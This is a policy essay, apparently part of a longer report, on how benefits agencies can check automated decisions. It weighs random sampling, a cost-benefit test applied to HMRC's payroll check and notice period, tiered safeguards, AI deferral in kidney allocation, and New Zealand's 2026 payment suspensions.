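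The rule can miss a very bad batch if the agency counts only the reversals that follow an appeal. Suppose half of a batch of 400 decisions are wrong. If 7% of the 200 people affected appeal, as in Michigan, and all of them win, the agency records 14 reversals. That is 3.5% of the batch, which is below the normal rate, so the batch would look better than usual. Counting successes as a share of appeals would instead overstate the error rate, because the people who appeal tend to have the strongest cases.

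A random sample avoids both distortions. The agency picks 400 recent decisions, whether or not anyone complained, and has officials who weren't involved decide them again. At half an hour each, this takes 200 hours. The officials should contact the person or the employer, since rereading the same file would mostly confirm the same mistake.

Even with a random sample, the three-standard-error rule detects only a change from the normal rate. A program that was wrong from its first day, as Robodebt was, would have a high normal rate and might never trigger the rule. The agency therefore also needs a fixed ceiling on wrong decisions, which it sets before launch and can't raise afterwards just because the system keeps exceeding it. The officials who examine the sample have to check each decision against the statute itself, or they could repeat DEWR's misreading and approve the unlawful cancellations.

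## When is a mandatory check worth its cost?

Every check, gate and record takes staff time, and while an official checks one person's file, somebody else waits. Making every check compulsory for every decision could easily leave people worse off.

### The case against checking everything

In *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024) object to rules that require the same set of safeguards for every use of AI in public benefits. A benefits office might use AI to turn scanned forms into text, to group similar cases or to refuse claims outright. Public consultation makes sense before a program starts refusing claims, but it would waste money for a text scanner. A right to opt out can even hurt people who don't use it, because the agency then has to run a second, manual process with the same staff.

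People also suffer under the manual systems that automation might replace. Before the pandemic, American states paid 97% of unemployment claims on time, but the share fell below 60% when applications surged. Nearly half of food stamp refusals in 2022 involved either a wrong decision by a human or a lack of proper notice. Someone waiting for a first payment goes without the money, just like someone whose payment an agency has wrongly stopped.

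Backlogs grow quickly when more files need checking than staff can handle. If an agency can check 1,000 files a week and 1,100 arrive, 5,200 people are waiting after a year, and the newest waits more than five weeks. Managers then press their staff to go faster. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears disputes about veterans' benefits, decided 52,661 cases in 2017 and 85,288 in 2018, according to SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*. The Board reported that 94% of its 2018 decisions were accurate, which is hard to believe after a 62% rise in output. Staff under this kind of pressure may sign off on a mandatory check without doing it properly.

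Slow checks also cost the public money when the flagged person isn't eligible. Each week that a claim from a family abroad waits in a queue costs £27.05 for the first child and £17.90 for each additional child. HMRC expected its travel-data exercise to save £14 for every £1 spent, while the Treasury usually asks for £3.

### Hearings, samples and accuracy

In *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Supreme Court gave welfare recipients many of the rights that people have in court. Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues argue in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* that the ruling's central premise, that such rights would make agencies' decisions accurate, has failed. US federal agencies now decide more cases than all the federal courts combined. They often use court-like procedures, but many still make far too many mistakes.

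One reason to make a check mandatory is that people can't always use the rights they have. In *The New Due Process*, Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer (2026) describe state courts where a bank, landlord or agency with a lawyer typically faces an individual without one. The individual may have every formal right to present evidence and still lose by default. Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer want judges to draw out the relevant facts themselves, and courts to monitor and reduce their own errors. In 1974, the law professor Jerry Mashaw proposed similar management of errors in welfare agencies.

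This criticism is much stronger against hearings than against checks like HMRC's payroll search. A hearing helps only people who ask for one and can argue their case, while a payroll search can protect a family that never opens the letter.

Martin and colleagues propose that officials regularly re-examine a random sample of a program's results, which they call putting a human "alongside the loop". This takes far less time than checking everyone. At half an hour per case, checking all 23,794 cases in HMRC's first rollout would have taken nearly 12,000 hours, compared with 200 for a sample of 400.

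The best evidence on sampling is discouraging. For nearly 15 years, the veterans' board had a team of lawyers review a random 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions and alert the judges to legal errors before the decisions went out. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues used this random selection as a natural experiment in *Quality review of mass adjudication* (2019), with data on nearly 600,000 cases. The review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court reversed the board.

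Internal records suggested that correcting errors conflicted with meeting the board's target for "accuracy". Every error the reviewers reported would presumably have lowered the board's score. Ames and colleagues, one of whom had run the board's quality review office, conclude that the board used the program to reassure Congress. This resembles the decoupling Meyer and Rowan described.

The board can also score highly and still do badly in court. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the court sent back about 80% of the board decisions that veterans appealed. If veterans appealed 5% of all decisions (an invented figure), the court would send back only 4% of the board's decisions, and nobody would know how many of the unappealed 95% were wrong.

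The experiment doesn't rule out sampling as a method. It compared reviewed drafts with unreviewed ones, so it could have missed an improvement in both, for instance if judges learned from the lawyers' comments and wrote all their later decisions more carefully. Unlike a payroll search, the lawyers' review looked for legal errors rather than new evidence. Ames and colleagues still favour quality review, but want courts and outside groups to monitor it.

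Sampling works best for mistakes that many people share. If a program contains a wrong income limit, checking a few hundred files will probably reveal it. But if the program assigns someone the wage record of another person with the same name, a sample will catch the mistake only if it includes that file. An agency whose program makes many individual mistakes like this therefore needs a check on each person.

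### A test for one check

A check on people whom a computer has flagged is worth its cost if

q × H > C + f × L

The check rightly clears a share q of flagged people and wrongly clears a share f. Each wrongful suspension causes harm and extra work H, each wrongful clearance causes a loss L, and checking one person costs C. The test resembles the balance in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, but it also counts mistakes in the person's favour.

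In HMRC's pilot, the payroll check cleared about 12% of the matches. Nobody established how many of the people cleared were eligible, so splitting the 12% between q and f requires a guess. The table uses National Audit Office figures where they exist and assumptions elsewhere.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| q | 11.8% | The pilot's 12%, minus f |
| f | 0.2% | Assumption: 2 of every 120 people cleared were not eligible |
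| H | £300 | Assumption: £200 for HMRC's enquiry, £100 for the family's trouble |
| C | £10 | Assumption: 15 minutes of staff time at £40 an hour |
| L | £6,300 | Estimated savings of £60 million from about 9,500 ineligible claims |

The £200 is a rough estimate. HMRC planned to find about 75,000 ineligible claims with the travel data, which would take about 123,000 enquiries at the pilot's success rate of 61%. It planned to spend £28 million on these and some smaller exercises, which comes to a little over £200 per enquiry.

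The left side of the test is 0.118 × £300 = £35.40. The right side is £10 + 0.002 × £6,300 = £22.60. The check is therefore worth £12.80 per person flagged, or about £305,000 for the 23,794 matches in the first rollout.

It would just pay for itself even if the family's trouble counted for nothing. With H at £200, the left side is £23.60, because a £10 check often saves a £200 enquiry. HMRC moved the check because it lacked experienced staff, but on these figures the check saves more work than it takes. (The comparison flatters the check somewhat, because HMRC did have temporary staff for the enquiries.)

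### Assumptions that reverse the answer

The result is most sensitive to the number of wrongful clearances, because each one costs 21 times as much as a wrongful suspension. If 4 of every 120 people cleared were ineligible instead of 2, the left side would be £34.80 and the right side £35.20, so the check would no longer be worth its cost. HMRC could estimate how many cleared claimants are ineligible by asking a random sample of them for proof of residence while continuing to pay them.

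The £6,300 loss may be an overestimate. A family with two children receives £44.95 a week, so £6,300 is about 2.7 years of benefit. If HMRC repeated the match every year and caught the family the second time, it would lose only about £2,340. The check could then wrongly clear 9 people in every 120 and still be worthwhile.

Harm is the hardest number to estimate, and using compensation to measure it could make wrongful suspensions look trivial. HMRC's £3,200 in compensation works out at 23p for each of the 14,156 people in the first rollout whom it found eligible or cleared by the payroll check. If one family in 25 fell behind on the rent and suffered £5,000 of harm, that alone would add £200 to the average.

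A check can also stop being worthwhile because the computer gets better. For instance, HMRC's new ferry and Channel Tunnel records should lead it to flag fewer eligible families. With the other figures unchanged, the payroll check would fail the test if it rightly cleared fewer than about 7.5% of the remaining matches, or if it took more than about 34 minutes a person.

Clearing more people isn't necessarily an improvement. The simplified payroll check in the first rollout cleared 22% of matches, about 100 more people in every 1,000 than the pilot's check did. If 95 of those 100 were eligible, clearing those 95 would save £28,500, but wrongly clearing the other 5 would cost £31,500.

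### The price of a month's notice

HMRC now gives claimants a month to answer before it suspends their payments. Four weeks' benefit for a family with two children is £179.80 at the 2026–27 rate.

Of 1,000 people flagged, the payroll check clears 120 and leaves 880. If 61% of those are ineligible, as in the pilot, HMRC pays 537 ineligible families for four extra weeks, at a cost of about £96,600. The notice protects the other 343 families, provided they all answer in time. The notice is therefore worth its cost if the average eligible family values avoiding a suspension at about £280 or more. HMRC's £200 enquiry cost doesn't count here because HMRC has to make the enquiry either way.

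If a suspension causes a family £100 of trouble, the month's notice fails the test that the payroll check passed. Other reasonable assumptions make the notice easier to justify. If HMRC later recovers half of the extra payments, the average harm needed to justify the notice falls to about £140. If one eligible family in 25 would suffer £5,000 of harm, the average harm rises to £300, and the notice is worthwhile even if HMRC recovers nothing.

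Paying four more weeks of benefit on each of the 75,000 ineligible claims that HMRC hoped to find would cost about £13.5 million over five years, less than 4% of the expected £366 million in savings. A government could reasonably pay that to give everyone a chance to reply before losing a benefit, whatever the average harm turns out to be.

### Between checking everything and checking nothing

An agency can save a lot of staff time by putting gates only on adverse decisions. Approvals and increases then go through at once, and officials examine a sample of them afterwards. Among adverse decisions, the checks can depend on how severe the harm is and whether the agency can undo it. A possible set of tiers might look like this:

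| Decision | Can the agency undo the harm? | Minimum check |
|---|---|---|
| Approval or increase | Mostly, though repaying money can hurt | Random sample afterwards |
| Small deduction | Usually, with back pay | Notice beforehand, random sample |
| Suspension of someone's main income | Only partly | Second source, notice and an official's decision |
| Finding of fraud, or loss of a home | Hardly at all | All of these, and the offer of a hearing beforehand |

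Martin and colleagues would set the level of scrutiny by how independently a program acts, but the severity of the possible harm is a better guide. Their approach sensibly separates a text scanner from a program that refuses claims, yet it could have missed the trouble at HMRC, where staff suspended every payment by hand. The sum of money is an imperfect measure of severity, because a family with savings may barely notice losing £44.95 a week that another family needs for food.

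Agencies can also let a program approve claims but require a person to make any decision to refuse. Clear cases get paid the same day, and officials can spend their time on doubtful ones. However, dishonest applicants may learn which answers bring automatic approval, so officials still have to examine a sample of the approvals. Officials who see only the claims the program would not approve may also start to treat each referral as a recommendation to refuse.

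### Sending uncertain cases to people

A program can also decide cases where its estimate is clear and send the rest to people. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) simulates this for kidneys from deceased donors. Nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered in the United States in 2023 never reached a patient. Many deteriorated while coordinators offered them to one person after another on the waiting list. Coordinators can save time by offering a kidney out of order, but that is unfair to the people they skip.

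The program estimates p, the chance that someone will accept the kidney within the first 100 offers. If wasting a kidney has a cost of 1 and skipping people needlessly has a cost of β, the expected costs are:

keep to the list: 1 − p

go out of order: β × p

Keeping to the list and skipping it have equal expected harm when p = 1/(1 + β). The researchers mainly used β = 0.5, which treats a wasted kidney as twice as bad as an unnecessary skip and puts the threshold at two thirds. Two models built from readable rules each gave a 99% confidence interval for p. A model recommended an action only if its whole interval fell on one side of the threshold. For example, a model with an interval from 70% to 80% would recommend keeping to the list, while one with an interval from 60% to 75% would abstain. If both models abstained or they disagreed, the program passed the kidney on for review.

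In a simulation using past records of 21,574 test kidneys, the program decided 93.5% of the cases and referred the other 6.5%, or 1,393 kidneys, for review. A more complex model reviewed those kidneys in place of a doctor. The simulation therefore can't show whether people would have decided those cases well, or how many of the kidneys the program flagged for faster placement would have reached a patient.

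A narrow interval also describes a group, so it can mislead about an individual. Suppose the program estimates with little uncertainty that 80% of kidneys of a certain type will be accepted within 100 offers. It keeps all of them on the list and is wrong about one in five. Similarly, an agency might have a very precise estimate that 90% of claimants with a certain travel record have moved abroad. The program would treat all of them as clear cases and never send the 10% who still live in the country to an official. Uncertainty can help an agency allocate reviewers' limited time, but the agency still needs evidence about a person before stopping their income.

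### New Zealand's suspensions in 2026

All these designs need enough staff to handle the cases that reach them. In 2026, New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development (MSD) misjudged how many cases there would be. A 2025 law required it to review certain payments at least once every 52 weeks. Parliament gave the bill its first and second readings on the day it was introduced, and it became law about five weeks later, according to News Wire's *Ministers told Parliament no benefits were cut* (2026). The ministry planned to automate parts of the reviews to free up staff.

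The reviews began in March 2026 and will cover about 330,000 people a year. MSD's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026) reports that the ministry expected a third of those who replied to report a change in their circumstances, but about 80% did. Fewer people than expected used the online form. If a form reporting a change takes 30 minutes and one without a change takes 5 (invented times), 1,000 forms would take about 417 hours instead of the expected 222.

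Forms piled up, and when the deadline passed, the ministry suspended payments to people who had answered on time. The backlog affected 2,460 people on a main benefit, whose arrears averaged NZ$390, and 11,990 who received supplementary help, whose arrears averaged NZ$140. Some people were in both groups. Some had their payments restored before the next one was due and lost nothing. The Public Service Association's *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026), a union press release, blames staff cuts, while the ministry blames its forecast, and both could be right.

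The Act also lacked an exemption that the ministry had meant to include, which would have protected pensioners' Winter Energy Payments from suspension. As a result, 16,270 people had theirs suspended. Waatea News' *MSD Knew Within Two Days* reports that a staff member queried a suspension on 30 April, two days after the winter payments began. The answer to this and later queries was that the system was working as the law required. Senior leaders did not learn of the full problem until 13 August. New Zealand's system had correctly applied a law that did not match the policy, unlike the Australian software, which had failed to follow a change in the law.

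The annual review was a mandatory check, but the ministry had set it up so that a claimant's payment stopped if the ministry didn't finish the paperwork in time. In June 2025, before the reviews began, the ministry had no system for tracking whether people had returned their forms. It later had to go through 51,000 files one by one to count the people affected by the backlog.

A gate that blocked the suspension of anyone with an unread form would have shifted the cost of the backlog to the ministry, which would have kept paying some people who no longer qualified until staff read their forms. For the gate to work, the ministry would first have had to record each form on arrival.
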